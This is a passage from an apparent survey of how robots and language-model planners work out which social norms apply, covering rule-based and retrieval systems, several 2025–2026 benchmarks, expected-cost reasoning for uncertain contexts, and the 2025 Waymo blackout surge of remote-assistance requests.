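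In Olson's terms, a norm is active when the facts of a situation logically entail its context, whether or not an agent is using it. He therefore uses "active" for what would be called "applicable" here. When SocialBot has a plan to reveal something, it runs through these steps:

1. It gathers the facts of the current conversation and a description of the proposed action.
2. It creates a temporary set of facts in which the action has happened, and adds its background knowledge.
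3. It checks whether the stored behavior follows from those facts. For example, telling somebody that Karli has dementia counts as sharing her medical records, because the knowledge base classes one as a type of the other.
4. It looks for a permission that covers the action in this context, and then for a prohibition that defeats it.
5. It answers if an undefeated permission remains. Otherwise, it says that it can't say.

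The background knowledge partly solves the problem of describing an action in the right terms. It lets the program reach a general rule from a specific action without a direct link between them, if somebody has entered the facts connecting them.

Olson's defeat rules treat time differently from ACT-R. If Karli says that her health conditions may go to her children and later says "Do not share my medical records", the later ban covers the earlier permission and cancels it. If she allows the program to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the ban is a narrower exception and holds regardless of which she said first. How often the program has used a permission makes no difference. With activation alone, a permission the program had used a hundred times could easily outweigh a ban Karli had stated once.

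Olson offers two defaults for when the program finds no relevant norm. Prohibitive closure forbids anything that no norm permits, and SocialBot uses it to protect privacy. Permissive closure allows anything that no norm prohibits, which Olson considers more reasonable for simple acts such as sitting on a couch. The delivery robot could use prohibitive closure for recording people and permissive closure for choosing where to wait.

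To test the program, Olson and a colleague wrote 1,536 short dialogues that covered every type of conflict between norms. SocialBot gave the expected answer in all of them. Olson compares this with random choice among five possible answers, which is a very low bar. More importantly, the researchers supplied the expected answers themselves. In one dialogue, Plato forbids the program to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates and then says "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say." Some people would take Plato's second sentence as an exception for juice. The perfect score shows that the program applies Olson's rules correctly in these dialogues, but not that the rules always match what speakers mean.

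The dialogues also concern only one kind of action, sharing a preference, which Olson acknowledges as one of several limits. SocialBot can use an obligation to approve a plan but not to create one, so "You must share my likes about AI" never prompts it to bring up the subject. It follows the wishes of the one person whose information is at stake, whereas a robot in a library has to consider a whole community. SocialBot also never faces a crowded scene, because a question about Karli identifies whose norms to consult. A delivery robot could combine the two methods, using activation to suggest prescriptions and logical checks to rule out forbidden actions.

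### Retrieval from past cases

Some norms are too abstract for cues or logical conditions to identify when they apply. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States tells engineers to put public safety first, but no short list of features identifies the situations where this matters. Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO, which he described in 2003, uses cases to address this problem. The society's review board has published opinions on many cases that connect particular provisions of the code to particular facts, and SIROCCO stores these connections.

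Someone first transcribes a new case into a restricted language as a sequence of events. SIROCCO then searches for past cases with similar facts and compares the most promising ones in more detail. It suggests provisions and precedents that may be relevant but leaves the ethical decision to a person.

McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use the connections between provisions and facts, and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO was better than both at predicting which provisions and past cases were relevant. The comparison with the reduced version is more informative for a robot's designer because it suggests that the experts' connections themselves improved retrieval.

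A delivery robot has no review board, but people will sometimes correct it. If somebody says "Not now, she's presenting", the robot could store the correction along with the facts that a person was addressing a group and the robot had announced a parcel. Over time, it would collect a set of examples for "Don't interrupt". However, the robot would have to transcribe its own cases, whereas people did this for SIROCCO.

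The cases should also record who did what to whom. A visitor interrupting a robot involves the same participants and action as a robot interrupting a visitor, so simple activation from "visitor", "robot" and "interrupt" would not distinguish the two. The Companion architecture, on which Olson built SocialBot, would distinguish them because it can retrieve cases by the similarity of their structure.

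Soar's episodic memory offers a version that takes less work, since it stores episodes automatically. But an episode only records what happened. If the robot spoke during last week's presentation and nobody complained, the most recent match would be an example of breaking the norm. The robot would also need to store people's reactions and treat silence as weak evidence of approval.

Existing robots mostly avoid these difficulties by retrieving norms in simpler ways. Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot stored its norms by type of place. Among systems built on language models, *RobotEQ* (2026) retrieves a document of norms for the robot's role, while Kim and colleagues put the household rules in the prompt and provide a separate tool for searching the robot's memories.

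## Using language and vision-language models to pick out the norms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, and a vision-language model can also take in images. Either can act as a robot's planner. The robot sends the model a prompt containing the instruction, a picture or description of the scene, and anything else the designer includes. The model then outputs the next actions.

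A language or vision-language model has no separate step for activating norms. It takes in the scene, the goal and any rules together and produces a plan, so the designer usually has to infer from the robot's behavior which norms were active. The designer can still choose how to give the model the norms, and this choice affects what can go wrong.

### Three ways to supply the norms

The simplest way is to write the norms into the prompt. For the delivery robot, the prompt might include "In the boardroom, wait for a pause before you speak", along with every other rule for the floor. The model receives all the rules each time it plans, so the robot doesn't have to search its memory. But the model still has to recognize when a rule's conditions hold. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household bans speakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. but lets the television run with captions and no sound.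 If a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot has to recognize that the rule applies at that hour and find a way to grant the request without breaking it.

This approach fails if the designer leaves a norm off the list. A rule can also go out of date if nobody updates the prompt. And a model can miss a rule in its prompt, or factor it in and still give the goal priority.

The second way, known as retrieval-augmented generation, is to keep the norms in a store and add only a few of them to the prompt. A program converts each stored norm into a list of numbers, does the same with a description of the situation, and fetches the norms whose numbers are most similar to the description's. Texts with related meanings get similar numbers, so "people are sitting in silence" can retrieve a norm about noise even though the two share no important words.

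The memory tool that Kim and colleagues gave their simulated robot works like this. It stores facts from earlier in the week, including house rules, and returns ten of them per search. Five are simply the most similar to the query. The other five are those of the remaining facts with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + 0.2\,e^{-d/0.5}$$

Here $d$ is the fact's age in days, counted back from the newest fact. A fact from the newest day gets a bonus of 0.2, and one from the day before gets 0.027. The bonus plays a similar role to the base level in ACT-R, but it doesn't depend on how often the robot has used a fact, so a habit can't build up. The tool also lacks ACT-R's threshold, so it returns ten facts even if none is relevant.

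Retrieval by similarity fails when the description leaves out what matters. If the delivery robot describes the boardroom as "a room with bookshelves and people sitting quietly", it will probably fetch the library's norms. The robot may also never search. In Kim and colleagues' system, the model has to decide to use the memory tool, much as a Soar agent has to decide to look something up. GPT-4o used the tool in about a third of its episodes or fewer, while the other leading commercial models used it in about two thirds or more.

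In one episode, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue towel that his wife keeps for guests. His remark gives no hint of a problem. Claude Fable 5.2 pointed out the mistake, while GPT-5.6 Sol just answered "All right, Arthur."

The third way is to rely on the norms that the model picked up in training. These cover far more situations than any list a designer could write. But the designer can't look up whether the model has a particular norm, which community it came from or how strongly people demand it. A norm may fail to influence the plan even though the model could state it when asked. A norm may also be wrong for the building, for example a norm of silence if the library has a corner where people are welcome to talk.

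A robot can combine all three, as Kim and colleagues' robot does. The tests below differ in which of the three they mainly measure.

### First-person video

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested the norms that models had learned in training. It used 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person video clips of everyday activities. For each question, a model had to choose the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping others conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The correct answer is to get to dry ground first.

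The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason on 53.7% of the questions, while people did so on 92.4%. Without the video, it scored 22.1%, slightly worse than always choosing the same option (25.3%), so the questions can't be answered from the wording alone. These scores are outdated because the models are from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their developers have released several generations since.

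The error analysis may have lasted better. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. Some reasoning errors were about whether an action was acceptable at all, and others were about which norm should come first. Errors about which norm should come first made up a larger share of the better models' errors.

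If this is right, better cameras would fix only a minority of the mistakes. But the line between the two categories isn't sharp. For example, a model might mention that a woman is on the phone but not treat this as a reason to be quiet, in which case it has perceived her correctly and still missed a cue. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried retrieval. Their program described each clip, found the five most similar situations among the other questions and gave them to GPT-4o as worked examples. This raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the examples' relevance, not from familiarity with the question format. In a repeat of the test on video from a robot's camera, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 5 of 11 questions correctly and people answered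 8, though 11 questions are too few to show much about robots.

### Which mug?

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, February 2026) tested a more specific use of norms, which is to work out what object a person is referring to. For example, someone in a shared kitchen asks an assistant to pass a mug, and three are nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. If the person is serving drinks, they probably mean the clean one. If they are cleaning up after an event, they probably mean a dirty one. The task determines which norm applies, and the assistant can use that norm to tell which mug is meant.

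To build their test, SNIC, they wrote 120 scenes of this kind and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they had predicted got or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 cases, which cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

Abrams and colleagues gave twelve language models a description of each scene and the same information in formal logic. On average, the models chose the predicted object in about 44% of cases. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to about 71%, and GPT-4.1 went from 59.6% to 99.6%. The list covered all the categories, so GPT-4.1 still had to work out which norm fitted the scene. The smallest Llama model reached only 26.6% even with the list. The formal logic made little difference on average, which suggests that unclear descriptions weren't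 the main problem.

The human answers make these results harder to interpret. Even in the 51 scenes that Abrams and colleagues kept, the share of people who chose only the predicted object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. Across all norms, exactly half chose only the predicted object, and another third chose it along with others. Agreement beyond chance was low for every norm and slightly below zero for several.

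So when a model without the list chose a different mug, it may have interpreted an ambiguous request as many people would. The list reminded the model of the norms, but it also showed how Abrams and colleagues wanted the ambiguity resolved, which probably explains some of the rise from 44% to 71%. The 9,000 cases are also less impressive than they seem, because they are all variations on 51 scenes and nobody checked the new versions with people.

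The 99.6% result is still useful to a designer because it shows that a model already fairly old in 2026 could pick the right norm from a short list, given a clean text description of the scene. But the delivery robot might have several hundred norms, and none of the tests here shows how performance changes as the list gets longer.

### Naming the norm in a story

A month later, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, reported much higher scores. They gave five models 30 short stories, both as text and as comic strips. The stories were about five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being on time and offering a seat to the elderly. For each story, the models answered eight questions, including what the norm was and whether anybody had broken it. The models got about 95% right for the text and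 84% for the comic strips.

The models performed worst on stories in which someone scolds a person for breaking a norm and then scolds the bystanders for saying nothing. A robot in a university building will rarely need to interpret such a situation.

The study is small, and GPT-4o, which scored highest, also wrote the stories and drew the comic strips. Chowdhury and colleagues redrew the six littering strips with another image generator, and GPT-4o again scored highest. They take this to rule out bias, but the check is limited because it covered only one of the five norms and left the text stories unchanged.

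The high scores are less surprising given the questions. A model asked "What is the norm?" can infer from the question that there is one. The people in Malle and colleagues' experiments also listed norms because somebody had asked for them, whereas a planner that has to deliver coffee gets no such question.

We may learn more about activation from the gap between text and pictures. The writer of a story has already picked out the facts that matter, such as the line and the person who steps in front of it, while a picture shows those facts among many others. But part of the gap arose because some of the comic strips were unclear. Even a person from outside the team who answered the questions about the knocking strips differed from the answer key in about 4% of cases.

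### Rules, reminders and facts

Two tests from 2026 gave conflicting results on retrieval. In *RobotEQ*, from May, models see an image from a robot's point of view and judge whether a particular action would be proper there. *RobotEQ* reports that knowledge from outside the model, such as the norms for a robot's role, consistently improved these judgments. In *NormAct*, from June, retrieved norms made almost no difference.

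*NormAct* is also the best comparison so far of stated and unstated norms, because only the hint in the prompt changes. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners on 550 simulated scenes. Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. Compliance with the norm of staying out of private rooms rose from 0.7% with no hint to 71.3% with the rule stated.

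The researchers then tried three further kinds of hint with Gemini 3 Pro alone.

| Added to the prompt | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| A broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A hint written by a second model | 74.2% | 50.2% |

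The five retrieved norms raised compliance by only about 3 percentage points. They came from Ziems and colleagues' NormBank, whose labels mix what people demand with what they merely expect. This small gain doesn't show that retrieval can't work, because nobody checked whether the right norm was among the five. The problem could be in the search, in NormBank or in how Gemini used the results.

In the more successful attempts, Rezaei and colleagues and the *RobotEQ* researchers gave their models specific actions to judge. In *NormAct*, the planner had to come up with the actions itself, and it received the norms before it had done so. Searching for norms again after the planner proposes an action might work better, but *NormAct* did not test this.

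Describing the relevant facts worked nearly as well as stating the rule, even though the description contained neither the norm nor any advice about what to do. This suggests that Gemini could usually get from the right facts to the right norm, and that picking those facts out of the scene was harder (the frame problem on a small scale). But the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was meant to test. A description of a café that mentions only the line of customers and where it ends is a strong hint about queueing. Gemini also reached the goal less often with these descriptions than with any other kind of hint in the table.

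A real robot has no person to write such descriptions, so the researchers trained a small vision-language model to write a similar short text from the image and the goal. The text points out the evidence and suggests a norm. The model named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but the planner, Gemini, followed the norm in only 50.2%. Gemini therefore broke the norm despite a correct hint in at least one scene in six.

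When the researchers hid the image from the small model but not from Gemini, the small model could only guess at a norm from the goal. Compliance fell to 36.7%, and Gemini reached the goal in only 31.6% of scenes. The share of scenes in which Gemini followed the norm but failed at its task rose from 4.2% to 20.9%. A plausible hint that isn't based on the current scene can do more harm than no hint, so a robot that adds such a step should base it on that scene.

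### A household with its own rules

The LUDIUS benchmark, which Kim and colleagues released in November 2026, is the best guide to how well models currently pick out norms, because it includes the newest models and lets them act. It has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks in different households. The model being tested controls a robot that can speak, move around and handle objects, and another model chooses how the residents react.

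One week, with 100 scored episodes, covers a family's celebration of Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with the family's rules in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 scored highest, each passing 87% of the episodes. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82%. Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights, passed 72%, and GPT-4o, first released in 2024, passed 37%.

GPT-4o scored low partly because of an error unrelated to norms. It often wrote a reply without using the command for speaking, so the residents heard nothing. When Kim and colleagues had a judge model assess only whether the robot had attempted an appropriate response, GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of the episodes and Grok 4.7 in 92%.

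In one episode, a resident called Emma wants something filling before an exam, but the family has a rule against eating seaweed soup before exams. Kim and colleagues describe eight attempts at this episode, four that passed and four that failed. The robot steered her away from the soup in all eight, so the rule was active every time. Two of the attempts failed because the robot held back rice cakes the family had set aside for a ceremony, although Emma's grandmother had already said that everyone could share them.

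A model could pass many of these episodes without using the prompt, by relying on what it learned about Korean customs in training. The test with reversed rules checks for this. It covered 11 episodes and seven models, and the model had passed under the original rule in 57 of the 77 model-episode pairs. Only one of those 57 failed under the reversed rule. In that pair, Gemini 4 Argon kept searching its memory until it ran out of calls, so the failure doesn't suggest that it was relying on the usual custom.

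A designer can therefore give the delivery robot local rules, such as "talking is fine in the library's east corner", and expect them to have an effect. But the result applies only to cases in which the model could already handle the original episode, and only one pair came from GPT-4o. Because the rules were in the prompt both times, the test doesn't show whether a model would detect an unwritten norm.

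Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of giving GPT-5.6 Sol information about earlier events in the week. Either the prompt contained the full text of every earlier scene, or the model used the memory tool. Across three of the households, the average success rate was 67.0% with the full text and 77.4% with the tool, though in one household it was slightly lower with the tool. Much of this material was about people's plans and preferences, so the result may not hold for norms, but it does show that a model won't necessarily make good use of information in its prompt.

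All five authors are affiliated with LUDO robotics, and two are also affiliated with the game company KRAFTON. LUDO has an interest in how people judge robots of this kind. Kim and colleagues also trained their own model for the benchmark, which raised its score in the Seollal week from 35% to 54%, still far below the leading models. They caution that gains on their benchmark aren't evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere. The affiliation doesn't justify dismissing the results, but someone without a stake in such robots should repeat the reversed-rules test.

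### Are stated norms really easier?

Current models pass up to 87% of episodes when the rules are in the prompt, while the planners in *NormAct* followed only 24.7% of unstated norms. The two figures come from different models, tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between them could have many causes.

GPT-4o's scores show how misleading such a comparison can be, since they make unstated norms look much easier than stated ones. It passed 37% of the episodes in the Seollal week, where the rules were in its prompt. It correctly answered 98.75% of the questions about text in Chowdhury and colleagues' test, where it had to identify norms that the stories didn't state.

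Only comparisons within a single test are informative, and there are two. *NormAct* found a rise from 24.7% to 63.8% when the prompt stated the rule, and Abrams and colleagues found a rise from 44% to 71%. The two results agree, even though the models and tasks differed. *NormAct* is the stronger evidence because its scenes contain visible signs of the norm and don't depend on how people interpret an ambiguous request.

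It's less clear that the planners failed to *notice* the unstated norms. Stating a rule draws attention to the norm, but it also signals that whoever wrote the prompt cares about it. A planner that had already considered the norm but put the goal first might follow the norm for that reason alone. *NormAct* sorted the failures with an automatic classifier. Failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials with no hint to 12.5% with the rule stated, while cases in which the planner sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. This supports the view that noticing was the main problem, to the extent that the labels can be trusted, since they depend on the planner's output.

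Broad reminders, which named a category without stating the rule, produced about half of the total gain in compliance. In the scenes where compliance improved, the planners must have been able to supply the rule themselves. The norm was therefore available to them but didn't affect the plan until the prompt raised the subject, which is close to focus theory's account of people.

Some of the unstated norms are also open to dispute. In the scenes about returning shared objects and washing used dishes, the three planners reached the goal in more than 60% of trials but never followed the norm. Both norms require extra work after the robot has reached the goal. A planner that stops there may be following the instruction literally, which some people would prefer. Even with the rule stated, compliance was only 50.0% for the shared objects and 42.7% for the dishes.

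The newest models still make mistakes when they aren't told what is appropriate. In some of Kim and colleagues' episodes, the robot has to decide whether to step in. About 40% of the leading models' failures in these episodes came from offering help or joining a conversation when they should have stayed out. For example, most of these models brought a resident her cup while she was reading. Kim and colleagues did not run the same episodes with a rule in the prompt, so it is unknown how much a rule would have helped.

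The direction of the difference is therefore fairly well supported, but its size for current models is unknown. It makes sense to write the floor's rules into the delivery robot's prompt and rely on training only for the rest. But the planners in *NormAct* broke the norm in more than a third of trials even when the prompt stated it, so the robot still needs a separate check of its plans against the prohibitions.

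## Choosing norms when the context is uncertain

Checking a plan against the prohibitions helps only if the robot knows which room's prohibitions to check, and it may not know this in the doorway between the library and the boardroom. Suppose the courier robot has stopped there with a parcel, and somebody asks, "Is that for me?" The library's norms forbid it to speak, but the boardroom's require it to answer a person who addresses it. The robot estimates from its cues that it should follow the library's norms with probability 0.4 and the boardroom's with probability 0.6.

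A robot in this position could follow one of four rules: act on the most likely context, obey every norm that might apply, minimize the expected penalty for a mistake, or ask. We can compare them using invented penalties. Speaking has a penalty of 10 if this is the library, because it disturbs everyone who is reading. Silence has a penalty of 2 if this is the boardroom, because it leaves one person without an answer. Asking has a penalty of 1, and the robot texts the front desk, waits for the reply and then does the right thing. The expected penalty for speaking or staying silent is the probability that it is a mistake, multiplied by the penalty for that mistake.

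| Rule | What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most likely context | Speaks | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Obey every norm that might apply | Stays silent, if prohibitions come first | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Minimize expected cost | Asks, because that is the cheapest option | 1 |
| Ask whenever in doubt | Asks | 1 |

### Acting on the most likely context

A robot that follows this rule only has to rank the contexts, without assigning penalties to mistakes. It also gets a set of norms that belong together, whereas combining norms from two different rooms can produce behavior that suits neither. The rule usually works well. With the penalties used here, it picks the option with the lowest expected penalty whenever the probability of the library is below 0.1 or above 0.5, and in the middle of a room the robot's estimate usually falls in one of those ranges.

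The rule fails in the doorway because it ignores how bad each mistake is. Even with a 0.49 probability of being in the library, the robot would speak, for an expected loss of 4.9, when staying silent would have an expected loss of about 1.

The method can be refined by requiring stronger evidence before the robot forms a belief. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, describe a control system for social robots that they tested on the humanoid robot Nao. The robot forms a belief about a person's emotion only after at least 30 readings, and only if more than half of them show the same emotion. A similar requirement would keep the courier from acting on a narrow lead, such as 40% for one context against 35% and 25% for two others. It would not help in the doorway, where the boardroom has a clear majority and speaking is still the worst option.

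### Obeying every norm that might apply

Many norms are compatible, so the robot can often follow both rooms' norms at once. It can keep its volume down and stay out of the way of the screen wherever it is, with little loss. The rule also limits the damage, since silence can lead to a loss of at most 2, while speaking could lead to a loss of 10. The rule is therefore attractive when a mistake would be very harmful, or when the designer has little reason to trust the robot's probabilities.

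A robot can usually obey several prohibitions at once, but prescriptions often conflict with prohibitions. The courier cannot both answer and stay silent, so the designer has to add a tie-breaker. If prohibitions always take priority, the robot ignores the person even when the probability that it is in the library is only 0.01. Ignoring the person then has an expected loss of 1.98, compared with 0.10 for answering.

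"Might apply" also has no natural cutoff, because no perception system rules out a context completely. A strict version of the rule would have the robot follow the café's norms even in the boardroom. The designer could tell the robot to ignore any context with a probability below, say, 5%, but then the rule would depend on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

Before choosing between two norms, the robot should look for an action that satisfies both well enough, as the phone owner did by whispering "hold on" in the library. The courier might show "One moment, please" on its display. If this carries a penalty of 0.5 in either room, that is lower than the penalty for asking. It is also lower than the expected penalty for speaking or staying silent when the probability of the library is between 0.05 and 0.75. Adding such an action to the robot's options may therefore help more than giving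 it better information.

### Minimizing expected cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot is in the library. The expected costs are:

$$\text{speak} = 10p, \qquad \text{stay silent} = 2(1-p), \qquad \text{ask} = 1$$

Silence has a lower expected loss than speaking when $2(1-p) < 10p$, that is, when $p$ is above 1/6. A robot that can't ask should therefore stay silent even if it is 80% sure that it is in the boardroom. Asking has a lower expected loss than speaking when $p$ is above 0.1, and a lower expected loss than silence when $p$ is below 0.5. A robot that can ask should therefore speak when $p$ is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and stay silent when it is above 0.5.

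Asking is most useful when the robot is least sure which action is best. This happens at a probability of 1/6, where speaking and staying silent both have an expected loss of 1.67. At 0.5, the robot is least sure of the room, but asking has no advantage because asking and staying silent both have an expected loss of 1.

The thresholds depend on the costs. If speaking in the library costs $a$, silence in the boardroom costs $b$ and asking costs $k$, then silence is cheaper than speaking when

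$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

and asking is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{k}{a} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{b}$$

| Situation | Costs of speaking, silence, asking | Silence is cheaper than speaking above | Asking is cheapest | Best option at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10, 2, 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Ask |
| The front desk is slow to reply | 10, 2, 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Stay silent |
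| The person urgently needs an answer | 10, 5, 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Ask |
| The nearest readers are far away | 3, 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.5 | Ask |
| The library is almost empty | 2, 2, 1 | 0.50 | Never | Speak |

In the almost empty library, both mistakes are equally bad, so the robot follows the norm for the most likely context. In the original example, asking is better than staying silent by only 0.2, so the best choice would change if the front desk were slightly slower. If the penalty for asking is above 1.67, asking is never the best option, however unsure the robot is.

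The rule also depends on probabilities that match how often the robot is right. If the true probability that the robot is in a library is 0.2 but it estimates 0.05, it will speak, at an expected loss of 2, when it should have asked. The point totals in the earlier context-recognition example are not probabilities. To convert them, a designer would have to record how often the robot was actually in a library when it got each combination of totals.

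### Who sets the costs

Only the ratios between the penalties matter, because doubling every penalty leaves the thresholds unchanged. This makes the penalties easier to collect, since a designer can ask people in the building how many unanswered questions would be as bad as one interruption in the library. The answer is five in the original example.

People will probably disagree, since the problems affect different people. Noise disturbs readers, silence hurts the person in the boardroom, and the front desk has to deal with the questions. A company that sells the robot may experience none of these problems directly, so it shouldn't set the numbers alone.

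*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, shows how much such values can matter. In its simulation, a fireman rescues people from a burning building, and one norm requires him to abandon the rescue when it becomes too risky.

The fireman first works out how important the norm is. Three experts rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. He gives less weight to the expert who disagrees with the others and arrives at 0.64, slightly above the plain average of 0.58. He then calculates the norm's relevance by multiplying its importance by his certainty that the situation is risky (0.5) and that he has the role of fireman (1):

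$$0.64 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.32$$

This score resembles an expected loss, because a serious norm that may not apply can get the same score as a minor norm that certainly does.

The fireman also compares the consequences of leaving and staying. In the example, abandoning the rescue gives him a 50% chance of survival, and continuing gives him a 25% chance of saving another victim. He values both lives equally, so the comparison favors leaving by 0.13 on the simulation's scale. He obeys the norm if this figure exceeds a threshold. A simpler fireman, used for comparison, leaves whenever more than a fixed share of the squares around him are on fire.

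The simpler fireman survived 79% of the rescues and saved 81% of the victims that a fireman who never gave up could save. The fireman who weighed the consequences survived 77% and saved 88%. When Criado and colleagues halved the value he placed on his own life, he survived only 36% of the rescues but saved nearly everyone who could be saved. Halving the value of the victims' lives instead had little effect, and he survived 80% of the rescues and saved 84% of the victims. A designer can't tell in advance which value will matter, and should vary each one to find out.

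The comparison provides little evidence about uncertainty. The fireman who weighed consequences also used his distance from the door and from the victims, which the simpler fireman ignored, and that alone could explain his better results. The relevance of 0.32 also doesn't affect whether he decides to obey, only how strongly he wants to leave once he has decided.

### Asking, and what happens when everyone asks

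Asking leaves the decision to people who know the place. The robot can also store the answer for later visits and share it with other robots. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's Nao asks for confirmation before it ends a conversation. This is sensible because the question takes a few seconds and a mistaken goodbye would cut somebody off.

The courier asks by text message to avoid disturbing the readers, but the person at the front desk can't see the doorway and may be wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the expected cost of asking at a probability of 0.4 rises to:

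$$1 + 0.04 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 2 = 1.52$$

Silence without asking costs only 1.2. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 4% of the answers are wrong.

Asking also takes longer when many robots ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

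In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals were already out at noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections until somebody answered. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistakenly report these stops as more than 1,500 cars. Not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and Waymo did not disclose the number of confirmation requests. The records therefore confirm that a surge of requests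 delayed cars, but they don't show how many of the stops it caused.

Much of the harm fell on people who had no part in the exchange. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

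KQED reports that 70 remote operators handled requests from about 3,000 vehicles nationwide as of March 2026, or one operator for every 43. It is unclear how many were on duty during the outage, and Waymo declined to give its operator-to-vehicle ratio, according to the transportation authority's summary.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and request help when they are unsure. He considered the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The two are hard to separate, though, because a car that stops and asks for help depends on someone being free to answer. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis blocked each other. Operators might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as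 independent.

A four-way stop is governed by a traffic rule, not an informal norm, but robots sharing a building could have the same problem. Suppose a clerk at the front desk takes 30 seconds to answer a question, and ten robots each ask one every 15 minutes. The clerk is busy a third of the time. If a power cut darkens the building and each robot has a new question after every three minutes of work, the clerk can't keep up, and on average about four of the ten robots will be waiting for a reply. Any that wait in doorways also break the norm of keeping doorways clear.

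Asking for help works well when robots are uncertain at different times, but a power cut makes them all uncertain about the same thing at once. One message to every robot can then replace many separate answers. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have this information before they reach an unlit traffic light. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests.

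The delivery robot also needs to track the length of the queue, because a longer wait raises the penalty for asking. Once that penalty exceeds 1.67, the robot should choose between speaking and staying silent without asking. If a designer treats the penalty as fixed, robots will keep joining the queue even when the wait is too long to justify it.

### Doubt about the norm and doubt about words

The courier in the doorway knew the norms but did not know which room it was in. It could also be certain that it is in the library but unsure whether the library forbids talking. In that case, it would help to ask about the rule but not to look around the room again.

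The belief interval stored with each norm records this second kind of doubt. Suppose the interval for the ban on talking is [0.3, 0.6], and the penalty is 10 for speaking if the ban exists and 2 for staying silent if it doesn't. Silence has a lower expected penalty than speaking at any value above 1/6, which includes the whole interval. The robot would need a narrower interval only to decide whether to ask, since asking has a lower expected penalty than silence below 0.5 but not above it.

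The robot can also be unsure about both the context and the norm. If the probability that it is in the library is 0.4 and the interval for the ban is [0.3, 0.6], the probability that speaking would break the ban is between 0.12 and 0.24. That range includes 1/6, so the robot can't tell whether speaking or silence is better, but asking is better than either throughout the range. The robot should ask "May I speak here?", which settles both doubts, because "Is this the library?" would leave the doubt about the ban.

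Vague words cause a different problem. A robot might have a norm against coming too close to people and measure its distance from someone as exactly 2 meters. Further measurement can't determine whether 2 meters is too close, because "too close" has no sharp boundary.

Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad handle words like "low" and "medium" with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. In their example, a distance of 2 meters is "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. The robot knows the distance, and the degrees describe how well each word fits it, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the distance is low.

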